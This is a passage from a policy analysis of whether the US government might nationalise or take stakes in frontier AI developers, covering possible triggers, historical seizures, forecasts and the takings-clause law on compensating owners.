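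People also disagree about whether a small stake would satisfy the public or lead to a bigger one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Intel's case gives some support to each side. After more than a year, the government's stake is still about 10% and Intel's managers still run the company. But Trump has said he wishes he had taken more, and whoever becomes president in 2029 could inherit the shares without having agreed to be a passive investor.

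## Full nationalisation and what could bring it about

Full nationalisation would go further than Sanders's bill, which would leave private investors owning half of each AI company. The government would own the companies outright, appoint their managers and decide what they built. The Trump administration has not proposed this, but a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly every task. An analyst writing in The Cairo Review sees the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning.

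A government might take over an AI developer because voters blamed it for mass unemployment, because officials thought its technology too dangerous to leave in private hands, or because it had gone bankrupt. Each kind of takeover would face a different obstacle.

### Anger over jobs

Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he warned other technology executives that taking everyone's white-collar jobs while snubbing the military would lead to "the nationalization of our technology", according to Futurism. Elon Musk called this a good point. Karp's warning combined two grievances, since a company that put millions out of work but supplied the armed forces would still have powerful supporters in Washington. Palantir depends on military contracts, so Karp also had a commercial reason to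 tell his peers to cooperate.

The trigger would be a fast rise in unemployment that voters blamed on AI. A rise of two percentage points, the guess in the Free Systems essay, is as good a threshold as any. Candidates would then compete to promise the toughest action, as some did over data centres in 2026. Full nationalisation would still require Congress to pass a law transferring the companies to the government, the courts to uphold it, and the Treasury to find the money to pay the owners.

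Elections can make government seizures more likely. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) presents a voting model of when governments seize foreign investments, which separates competition for power from legal limits on whoever holds it. In the model, increasing political competition raises the risk of seizure where competition is weak or moderate. Competition for the US presidency is already fierce, so this prediction doesn't carry over directly, but the distinction between competition and legal limits still applies. If voters turned against AI companies, elections could work against the owners, whose protection would come from the Constitution, the courts and the Senate's 60-vote rule.

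Anger over job losses would probably not lead to full nationalisation, because most of what angry people want does not require it. Congress can tax AI companies, restrict automation or pay displaced workers without taking ownership. If the government owned OpenAI, an office worker who lost a job to ChatGPT would have lost it to a government product, and few politicians would want to defend that. A large public stake that paid dividends would be easier to promise. Anger might still make politicians much readier to act when a security scare or a bankruptcy gave them the chance.

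### A security project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) that the US government would bring all frontier AI research under its control through "The Project", a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. He expected this because he thought superintelligence would decide the balance of military power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a similar programme later that year.

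*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the government could run a superintelligence project. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Harris and Harris argue that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers, so American breakthroughs may reach China's military before they reach America's. They expect the government to see the need for a project suddenly, perhaps after a shocking demonstration or a serious AI-enabled attack.

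The project Harris and Harris describe would start with a new data centre far from any city. Teams studying whether existing sites could be made secure enough had provisionally concluded that they could not. Some attacks costing about $20,000 could put a multibillion-dollar site out of action for six months. The Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security, would probably supervise the project. The project would also have to disrupt rival programmes abroad, because Harris and Harris do not think defensive security alone could protect it.

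Even so, they stop well short of proposing that the government run everything. Most of the energy and security specialists they spoke to, including some in government, doubted that it could manage such fast-moving research from day to day. A government project would also be hard to fund. The big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of all federal discretionary spending, and a secure project would cost significantly more. Harris and Harris therefore favour a partnership in which investors keep earning returns from models that are safe to sell, while the government pays for security and oversight.

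Timing is the biggest obstacle to full nationalisation. Harris and Harris think Congress would provide enough money for a fully public project only after AI had shown abilities obviously like those of a weapon of mass destruction. By then it would be too late to build a secure site. Officials could seize the existing companies instead, but they would get the same buildings, suppliers and staff that had worried them.

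The Cairo Review's analyst expects a slower process. Officials would first require developers to report their work and submit to testing, then demand a say over some training runs and releases, and then bring part of the development into classified facilities. They would consider seizure only if those steps failed or a crisis struck. He lists four developments that could speed this up:

- a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology
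- a major training run or advance that officials learn about too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough

Anthropic's Mythos was a mild version of the danger-threshold case. In spring 2026 the company judged the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. The voluntary testing and brief export control that followed were a fairly modest reaction, which suggests that it would take something much worse to bring about a state project.

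### A rescue after a crash

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders (2026), makes the most developed case for nationalisation as a rescue. They wrote it in August, when SpaceX's newly listed shares had fallen sharply and investors were asking whether AI developers would ever make lasting profits. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses much of its value within months, when a better one appears. The leading models are similar enough to hold prices down, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. A developer could therefore go bankrupt even with hundreds of millions of users.

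If that happened, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take over the company and split it in two. Research and product design would become something like a national laboratory, under Congress's supervision. The computing operation would work like an electricity or water utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Executives and investors would get no generous payout, and researchers would move to civil-service pay.

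A rescue avoids the obstacle of price, since a bankrupt company costs little to buy, but running it would be expensive. If OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 continued at the same rate for a year, it would total about $44 billion, more than a fifth of the roughly $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders say Congress spends on all research and development. Schneier and Sanders would save money by training fewer and smaller models. But if free models are already close behind, a public developer that slowed down would soon be offering something people could get free elsewhere.

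It is also unclear whether the government would be the buyer. Google, Amazon or Microsoft could afford a failed developer and would want its staff and customers. The government would become the owner only if officials rejected those buyers, perhaps on competition grounds, or if nobody wanted to take on the computing contracts. Governments that take ownership of companies often give it up. The US government became the majority owner of General Motors in 2009 and later sold its shares.

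A crash looks less close than it did in August, because investors have become more confident, as Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's latest funding round showed. A public stake could make a rescue more likely, since a government that held 5% of OpenAI would have an investment to protect. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* mentions the argument that government shareholdings make companies too big to fail.

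### When governments have seized companies before

Economists and political scientists have studied seizures mainly in oil, mining and foreign-owned manufacturing. The best-known theory is the "obsolescing bargain", which Raymond Vernon described in 1971. Before an oil company drills, the government needs its money and skills, so it offers good terms. Once the company has built the wells, it cannot take them away, so the government can demand more and may eventually demand full ownership.

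This does not explain why a government would seize a company instead of taxing it more. Higher taxes would usually be better for the government too, since private oil companies tend to be more efficient and seizures have often reduced output. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011) explain the choice in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* with a model in which the government weighs an immediate gain against later losses.

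As a simplified example, suppose an oil field earns $10 billion in a normal year and the government taxes half. If the government seized the field, it would run it less well and collect $4 billion a year afterwards instead of $5 billion, losing $10 billion over the next ten years. Seizing the field in a normal year would bring in only an extra $5 billion immediately, but if the oil price jumped and the field earned $30 billion that year, seizing it would bring in an extra $15 billion, more than the later loss. Both sides would do better with a tax that rose with the oil price, but the government enforces its own contracts, so nobody can make it keep to such a deal.

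The evidence fits the model. An earlier version of the study, which the three economists summarised for VoxEU, covered 73 oil nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were very high, and they almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Governments were also more likely to seize companies when there were few checks on the executive. This held within a single country over time, so a country with strong institutions becomes riskier for owners if those institutions weaken.

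Seizing a frontier developer would currently bring a government little immediate financial gain. A government that took over OpenAI in 2026 would have acquired a company with large losses, whose future profits depend on continued progress that the takeover could disrupt.

The risk of takeover could rise if AI technology matured. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries and found that, unlike mining and oil companies, they did not generally lose bargaining power over time. Governments could gain the stronger bargaining position when a technology was mature and the business had few links abroad. Where technology kept changing, the companies' power declined very slowly or grew. By this reasoning, takeover risk would be greatest if AI progress slowed and one or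 two developers began earning enormous profits from products that no longer needed much research.

Most of these seizures hit foreign owners, who cannot vote, so the findings may overstate the risk for American companies in the United States. But most Americans own few shares, so politicians could portray a takeover as taking from the rich. American legal checks are strong by the standards of these studies. The two conflicting rulings on Anthropic in 2026 are mixed evidence of whether those checks are weakening.

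### Data centres, model weights and staff

Data centres are the assets most like oil wells, because nobody can move them once they are built. But a government that took over Anthropic would mostly acquire leases and large bills from Amazon and Google. To control the data centres, it would have to seize parts of those much bigger companies or order them to keep serving Anthropic. It would also have to keep buying new chips, many of them made in Taiwan.

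Model weights are easier to take because they are files, and some of Claude's are already on government systems. But they go out of date quickly, so a government that seized the world's best model would have an ordinary one within a year unless it could train the next.

That depends on whether the staff stay. Schneier and Sanders accept that researchers unhappy with civil-service pay would leave if private companies still paid more. A rescue after a general crash might keep more of them than a takeover during a boom, because they would have fewer places to go. Harris and Harris regard the many Chinese nationals working at American developers as a possible route for spies, and strict vetting for a security project could remove people it needed. Foreign customers might also leave if they did not want to send their data to a company owned by the US government.

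The protection that staff give a developer against nationalisation may not last. In February 2025, insiders told Harris and Harris that AI already wrote up to half of the code at their companies. If AI systems came to do most of the research, a government could take the weights and data centres and carry on without most of the staff. Nationalising a developer would then be much more like nationalising an oil field. Mass job losses and fears about superintelligence would probably peak at about the time the staff became less necessary, since the same advance in AI would cause all three.

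### China's approach

China's government could take over its AI companies more easily than the American government, but it has less need to. It already requires companies to register their models, and it can steer them through data rules, purchasing, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned enterprises. The Cairo Review's analyst calls this "steering before seizure". He thinks Beijing worries that a blunt takeover would drive away talented engineers and slow research. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the role of private companies in the economy.

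Beijing also has ways to keep staff from leaving. Harris and Harris cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, made some employees hand in their passports, and that local officials phoned headhunters who tried to recruit its staff. The US government could not easily do the same in a takeover.

According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might go further if an indispensable company resisted its guidance, a model caused a major political or safety incident, war threatened over Taiwan, or an American developer made a dangerous breakthrough first. Even then, it would probably start with tighter licences and a stronger Communist Party presence inside the company. China and the United States each tend to see the other's controls as a sign of militarisation, so if Washington took over its AI companies, Beijing would have a reason to tighten its own controls.

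### Whether the government needs to own the companies

The research group Convergence Analysis made the main theoretical case for soft nationalisation in 2024, in answer to Aschenbrenner. It argued that the government could satisfy its security concerns in nearly every situation by combining smaller measures, and would take over companies only as a last resort. It listed thirteen groups of these measures, including oversight of daily operations, vetting of customers, restrictions on where researchers may work, control of computing power and government shareholdings. In one of its scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top American researchers in 2027 with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and Washington imposes only a low degree of control in response.

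The group gave three main reasons why full nationalisation was unlikely. American policymakers believed in private competition. Microsoft, Google and Meta had built their AI work into the rest of their businesses, so separating it would cause chaos. And the companies were too expensive to buy, with several worth over $1 trillion and the chipmaker Nvidia worth $3 trillion.

One critic replied that these reasons would matter little if the government became really frightened of superintelligence, because officials who believed that AI could decide the fate of civilisation would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. The group answered that a government mainly wants control over hacking tools, weapons and China's access to the technology, and would gain little more by owning the commercial business. It also expected lawmakers to take several years to become as worried as AI researchers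 are, and to try many smaller measures in the meantime.

The events of 2026 support much of this, since officials gained some control without owning any developer. But they improvised, and their actions show little sign of the steady escalation the group described. One of the group's three reasons also now looks weaker. A Republican administration has taken shares in about 40 companies, so American policymakers are evidently less attached to purely private ownership than the group assumed. The companies' size has become a bigger obstacle, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone are now worth more than $2.8 trillion. The events of 2026 did not test the critic's main point, because the government was never frightened enough.

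Sam Altman's position is close to Convergence Analysis's. Answering questions on X in early 2026, he said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He added that a takeover did not seem very likely on the current course, and that a close partnership between governments and developers was important, according to SoylentNews. The technology journalist Casey Newton, in a podcast that Futurism quotes, interpreted Altman's dealings with the Pentagon as an attempt to reduce the pressure for a takeover.

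Someone else in that session asked whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, who headed its national security partnerships, said no, because OpenAI controls which models it deploys. OpenAI's later agreement to delay GPT-5.6 is consistent with her answer, but it shows how much a government can get from a company that remains entirely private.

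### The case for a takeover

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a handful of very rich men should not control it while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at risk. He attacks Anthropic for promoting a draft bill under which regulators would block a model's release only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which seems unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal.

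His better argument is that if AI developers sincerely believe their work could kill everyone, the public has a strong claim to decide whether it continues. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Ackerman suspects that some such forecasts are hype, but points out that outsiders cannot check. But compulsory inspections could let them check without nationalisation. A government that owned the developers might not slow the work either, since Harris and Harris want it involved partly to stay ahead of China.

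Schneier and Sanders make the more practical case. A public developer could publish how its models work, use only properly licensed data and refuse advertising. It could also save electricity by training one model where competing companies now train several. They also argue that OpenAI and Anthropic began with public-spirited missions, so public ownership would return them to their original purpose.

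They point to Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, which already have public AI labs. Those examples support a weaker conclusion than theirs, because none of these countries had to nationalise a leading developer to create its lab. The United States could also fund a public lab alongside the private companies. This would probably cost less than buying a healthy developer, and would give people a choice of supplier. But it would not give the government control over what the private companies do, which matters most to Ackerman.

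### The case against

Adam Thierer opposes both full ownership and smaller stakes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI products will be useful, and that competing companies find out by trying many things and dropping the failures. Under public ownership, he argues, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support, partly for political reasons. He also sees a danger to free speech, because a government that owned the chatbots could influence the answers people get about the government. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everybody.

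Thierer's argument is much stronger against full ownership than against a small stake. A passive 5% holding would leave OpenAI competing with Anthropic much as before. A single owner of both would have little reason to let them compete, and would probably merge their research to save money. The oil research partly supports him, since privately run companies usually produced more. But that research measured efficiency, and people who want AI to develop more slowly may not mind if a public developer is less productive.

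Even some supporters of a state project worry about the power it would concentrate. Harris and Harris warn that superintelligence would put traditional checks and balances under unprecedented strain. They want several people to approve major decisions independently, as with nuclear weapons. They also want to protect whistleblowers, let overseers talk directly to researchers, and, if a model became persuasive enough, bar anyone on the project from using it alone. They still prefer an American project to a Chinese one, which they think would leave a superintelligence under Xi Jinping's personal control.

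Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has raised the same worry about merging the leading developers into a single project. While several companies compete, a president who wanted to misuse AI would need to win over more than one of them, and a company that refused, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, could still sell to others. Under a single state project, researchers who objected would have no other employer to go to, and the public would have no rival model to use.

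Supporters of a takeover can reply that power is already concentrated. Seven founders decide most shareholder votes at Anthropic, and the public cannot vote them out. A takeover would transfer that power to a president whom voters can remove, but who also commands the army and the police. A company run by a commission with members from both parties, like the one in Sanders's bill, would be much safer than one run by an agency that reports directly to the White House.

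### Forecasts and betting odds

Traders on the American exchange Kalshi can bet on whether the US government will take "operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. The price implied a 37% chance on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026), and 40% in June, according to Octagon AI. By then traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, each paying $1, so they were risking a few hundred dollars between them. The wording also covers more than nationalisation, since a conservatorship would probably count and a temporary takeover of a single project might.

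Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy a more careful question. It assumed that someone in the United States would be the first to develop a very advanced kind of AI, which they call AIR-10, by 2035, and asked how likely a government-led project was to build and acquire it. The average answer was 34%, but the participants were very unsure, with an average range of 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave a higher figure (40%) than the forecasters (28%). The participants divided the 34% among five kinds of project:

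| Kind of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A nationalised private company | 4% |
| A private company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Even if the government did lead the world's most important AI project, these participants thought the odds were about seven to one against it having nationalised a company to do so.

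Other forecasts are much higher but less reliable. *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* on Manifold Markets, where people bet with play money, stood at 65% in June 2026, with 39 participants. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) gave a 40% chance of "hard" nationalisation for at least one frontier company, but only two people had answered. An older Metaculus question asked whether the group that develops the first AGI will belong to a nationalised organisation. It had 69 forecasters, and the typical answer was 12%.

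The two forecasts with the most careful methods or the most participants gave the lowest probabilities of nationalisation. These low figures also fit the other evidence better. Buying a successful developer would cost over a trillion dollars, seizing one would drive away staff, and officials have already obtained a lot by asking. The Kalshi price is more plausible as an estimate of the chance that the government will temporarily run some AI company or project, perhaps during an emergency.

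## What owners are paid when a government takes a company

If Congress took a profitable AI developer into public ownership, the owners could claim roughly what their shares would have sold for without the takeover. If the government rescued a failing developer, its owners might get nothing, and the courts would probably accept that. Most takeovers in rich democracies since the 1970s fit this pattern. The law is much less settled on whether the government would owe compensation if Congress made a company pay a tax in shares, or if officials demanded a copy of a model's weights.

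### Whether a president can seize a company alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, hours before steelworkers were due to begin a national strike. The companies' presidents stayed on as operating managers for the government, and the order let the companies keep paying dividends. The companies obeyed under protest, sued, and won within eight weeks. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

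Two laws then allowed seizures under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. One was the Defense Production Act, whose procedure government lawyers called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes. That rejection matters because Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in a separate opinion that later courts have relied on more than the majority's, that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A president who seized OpenAI today would be close to the weakest case, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953.

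The steel case does not protect companies from Congress, which the majority said could authorise "the taking of private property for public use". The case also suggests that owners should try to stop an unauthorised seizure at once rather than sue for money later. Truman's lawyers argued that the mills could recover full compensation if the seizure turned out to be unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted this, because earlier cases suggested that owners might not be able to claim compensation when officials had acted without legal authority. The Court also thought the damage to a running business would be hard to measure. An AI developer would probably suffer more of that damage than a steel mill, since many researchers could resign in the eight weeks that the steel seizure lasted.

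A president can avoid the problem by getting the company to agree. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* starts with the steel case in examining whether the government may acquire shares in companies. But shareholders have trouble challenging a deal their own board accepted, as AIG's shareholders found.

### What counts as a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation even when the government takes only a small part of a property. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that a New York law requiring a landlord to accept cable television equipment on part of a roof was a taking. Ilya Somin, a law professor, cites that case in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) to argue that seizing half of a company's stock is as much a taking as seizing all of it.

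Temporary control can also require compensation. During the Second World War the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it compensate one company, Pewee Coal, for losses caused by the government's decisions. The award was only about $2,241, so a right to compensation can be worth very little if the government runs a business much as its owners would have.

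Owners have a weaker claim when the government restricts a business without taking possession. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that courts ask whether the rule has destroyed all the property's economic value. If it has not, they consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure. Lawyers call these three questions the Penn Central test, after a 1978 case about the railroad's plan to build offices above Grand Central Terminal, which was unrelated to the government's takeover of the railroad.

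By this test, Anthropic would have had a weak claim over the export control that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The company lost sales for a while but kept its models and its other business, and investors still valued it highly. A permanent ban on selling any frontier model would be much closer to a taking. Even then, the government might argue that it was responding to an emergency, and Musser notes that courts sometimes excuse it from paying in emergencies.

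A government could also force owners to sell. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app to an owner from a country it did not consider an adversary or see the app banned in the United States. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, describes the company's argument that this was an uncompensated taking. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in December 2024, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free-speech challenge without deciding whether it was a taking. If Congress made Amazon and Google sell their stakes in Anthropic, the two companies would therefore probably have to accept whatever buyers offered, even if a deadline lowered the price.

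### How courts set the price

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay "a full and perfect equivalent" for what it takes, according to a passage quoted in Justia's *Just Compensation*. In practice this usually means fair market value, the amount a willing buyer would pay a willing seller in cash. The rule is meant to leave the owner as well off in money as if the government had taken nothing, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970).

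A court valuing Anthropic would start from the stock price, since its shares trade every day. OpenAI's value would be harder to establish, because the best evidence is a funding round in which investors bought less than 1% of the company. Experts for the owners and the government could easily reach figures hundreds of billions of dollars apart.

The government would have several arguments for a lower figure. One is that most of a frontier developer's value depends on profits it has yet to make, some of them from AI that does not exist. Courts count uses of a property that people can reasonably expect in the near future, but leave out the owner's "speculative schemes". This argument seems weak against a listed company, since investors are already paying for those expected profits. It would be stronger against a private company whose last share sale took place during a boom.

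Courts also sometimes exclude from compensation value that depends on the government's own property. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973), the government took land from ranchers who also held permits to graze cattle on nearby public land. The permits made the ranch worth more, but the jury could not count the increase. The rule would probably take little off the price of a healthy AI developer, which has many sources of value besides government permission. The same reasoning could eliminate the entire price of a company that survives only on public loans.

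Courts base compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the taker gained. That could help a government that wanted control of Anthropic without paying for the whole company, because the special shares held by the founders and the trust decide who sits on the board but carry no claim on profits. The nearest comparison may be *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a power company that owned the right to flood 1,540 acres of Virginia farmland belonging to someone else. The government took the land for a reservoir and destroyed that right, for which nobody could find a market price.

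The justices said the lower court could value everything the government had taken and then divide the sum between the landowner and the power company. But the company's share should be based on the land's value for farming, timber and grazing, reduced to account for the chance that the company would never have flooded it. An earlier award of $65,520 was too high because it treated the company as if it owned the land outright.

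A court could do something similar with Anthropic by valuing the whole company and asking how much money each holder had lost. The trust would have lost power but no income. The founders could say that losing control had reduced the value of their other shares, and public investors could say the same if government-appointed directors ran the company less profitably. These losses might be large, but the holders would have to prove them. A shareholder whose stock the government had taken would only need to show the market price.

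Owners could also ask for more than the market price. Companies that buy a whole rival usually pay a premium over its share price, often 20% to 40%, because they are buying control. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would have trouble claiming this premium, since they have never had control of the company.

### A price that the threat has already lowered

A company's shares may fall if investors expect the government to take it, but the government cannot use that fall to pay less for the company. The U.S. Supreme Court says that courts must ignore any rise or fall in value caused by the public project itself. In the Virginia case, it added that "no weight should be given to the prospect of governmental appropriation".

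Suppose a developer's shares trade at $100 when the president proposes a law to nationalise it. They fall to $60 before the law passes, while shares in similar companies that the law would not cover fall by 10%. A court could conclude that the developer's shares would have been worth about $90 without the plan, and award about $90 a share rather than $60. If the shares had risen to $130 because investors hoped for a generous payment, the court would ignore that increase too.

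The rule protects owners less when fear of a takeover is vague and long-standing. In the 1970 case, the government had taken land in Kentucky for a reservoir and for recreation areas beside it. Owners of the recreation land would get only its value as farmland if it had probably been part of the project since the government committed itself, but its much higher value as lakeside land if the government had added it later. Courts therefore need to know when a project began. A congressional bill would give them a date, but investors who had worried about nationalisation for five years might have pushed the share price down before any definite plan existed, and owners would struggle to recover that part of the loss.

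Officials could also lower a company's value with restrictions that had another purpose, such as export controls, and then buy it. The owners would have to convince a court that the restrictions were part of the takeover. That could be hard to prove after a year like 2026, when different agencies pursued conflicting policies towards Anthropic.

### Whether model weights are property

Trade secrets are property, and the government may have to pay for taking them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered health and safety data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data, and a new law let the agency publish some of it and use it when assessing competitors' products.

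The outcome depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could disclosing or using it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Gave no promise of secrecy for such data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Let companies mark trade secrets and promised to protect them | Yes |
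| After 30 September 1978 | Told companies that the agency could disclose and use the data within set limits | No |

Musser applies the ruling to AI. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces a model's weights, so developers depend mainly on trade-secret law to protect them. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. If the government published Claude's weights, Anthropic could lose most of the model's value.

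Anthropic's loss would be less clear if the government copied the weights and kept them secret, because the company would still have the model and could still sell it to everyone else. A court might award the licence fee the government had avoided paying, perhaps with compensation for the greater risk of theft. Models also go out of date within months, so a payment for one model would be a small fraction of the company's value.

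Developers now voluntarily allow tests of their models before release. A developer that shared its model under a written guarantee of secrecy would have a good claim to compensation if officials later published the model or passed it to a competitor, but a weak one without the guarantee. Musser suggests that regulators avoid promising secrecy, though that would presumably make companies less willing to cooperate.

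Owners usually cannot block such a taking if they can sue for payment afterwards. The Monsanto ruling overturned an injunction for that reason. Musser describes a later case about tobacco companies' formulas, in which an appeals court struck down an entire Massachusetts disclosure law, partly because it gave the companies no way to claim compensation. AI companies have begun to make similar arguments. xAI sued in December 2025 over a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data. In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such broad disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed.

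### Whether a tax paid in shares is a tax

Sanders's bill would take half of each AI company's shares and calls this an excise tax, which is a tax on an activity, in this case running a large AI business. The government would owe the owners nothing if the courts agreed, but would owe them the value of the shares if the courts ruled it a taking. Sanders puts that value at $7 trillion, about what the federal government spends in a year, so the public would be paying full price for the fund that held the shares.

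Somin thinks Sanders's plan is obviously a seizure, even if it is called a tax. Control over how property is used is a central part of owning it, and Sanders says openly that he wants control. If calling a seizure a tax made it one, the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in rights to use the land, or a charity by demanding a one-time tax payable in the right to run it.

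The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed the idea behind the bill, anticipated this challenge in their paper *Sharing the Algorithm*. They first argue that every tax takes private property without paying for it. A tax also doesn't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax on oyster packers, payable in empty shells that the state put back in Chesapeake Bay to help new oysters grow. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that issuing new shares makes a company's existing shares worth less but does not confiscate them.

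The oyster case helps them less than it seems to. Maryland took 10% of the shells and could ask for their value in money instead, but the shells gave it no vote on how to run the packing business. The LPE Project article points out that the court treated shells as ordinary articles of commerce, much like cash. Courts might treat shares in a listed company the same way, because owners can sell them within seconds, but no court has decided that. Shares in OpenAI would be a harder case because they have no public market.

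Bearer-Friend and Polcz also list features that courts use to tell a taking from a tax. Sanders's levy has some of them:

| A levy looks more like a taking when it | Sanders's levy |
|---|---|
| Falls on a particular owner instead of a broad group | Covers all AI businesses above $200 million in yearly receipts, a group but a fairly small one |
| Demands a particular piece of property | Demands new shares in the company itself, with votes |
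| Serves one particular public purpose | Goes to a separate fund, though Congress could spend the payouts on many things |

They think the biggest open question is whether Congress must set the amount of a tax in dollars, even if people can pay it in something else. Sanders's bill sets no dollar amount and instead requires a company to hand over enough shares to give the government half of it. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against a Minnesota county that had sold a woman's home for $40,000 to collect a debt of about $15,000 and kept the difference. The government may collect only what a taxpayer owes, and without a dollar amount it is hard to say what an AI company owes.

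Opponents could also call the levy a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be impractical for a tax on AI companies, most of which are in a few places. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that courts have never settled how broadly this rule applies. The Supreme Court's 1911 decision to uphold an early federal tax on corporations as an excise on doing business also favours Sanders.

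The bill would probably lose in court in its present form, although Somin seems too certain about a question no court has faced. Congress could improve its chances by charging a fixed sum and letting companies pay in cash or shares. But most companies would then choose whichever left them with more control, and the government would not get the shareholder votes Sanders wants it to have.

### What owners received in American takeovers

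American governments have taken over far more failing companies than healthy ones. An important exception was the railways, which President Woodrow Wilson took control of in December 1917 for the First World War. Congress promised the companies a yearly payment, similar to rent, equal to their average operating income over the three years before the takeover. The government returned the railways in 1920.

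**Penn Central and Conrail.** The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970. In 1973 Congress passed a law that transferred its lines, and those of several other bankrupt railways, to a new company called Conrail, which began running trains in 1976. The law paid the old companies in Conrail securities. The Supreme Court accepted this because the owners could sue the government if the securities were worth less than the railways. Penn Central pursued its claim, and the government settled it around the start of 1981 for about $2.1 billion. Although the railway had lost money for years, its land, track and trains could still have been sold. The creditors had the first claim on the company's assets, and the old shareholders kept only a small part of the reorganised company.

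**AIG.** In September 2008 the insurer AIG was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it $85 billion and demanded nearly 80% of its shares, which left the old owners with about a fifth of the company, and later less. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued the government for at least $25 billion. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the shares, but he awarded no damages because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shareholders would have had nothing. He called it troubling that the government could break the law and pay nothing.

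In 2017 an appeals court threw out even the finding of illegality, because the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. AIG's board had already declined to join the suit. The same problem could arise at an AI developer if the government controlled its board, because the government's appointees would then decide whether the company sued.

General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. A new company, mostly owned by the US government, bought its good factories and brands, and the old company kept most of the debts. Old shareholders received nothing. Bondholders, who were owed about $27 billion, and other unsecured creditors received 10% of the new company and rights to buy up to 15% more. The government lost roughly $10 billion on the rescue, so it does not appear to have profited at the shareholders' expense.

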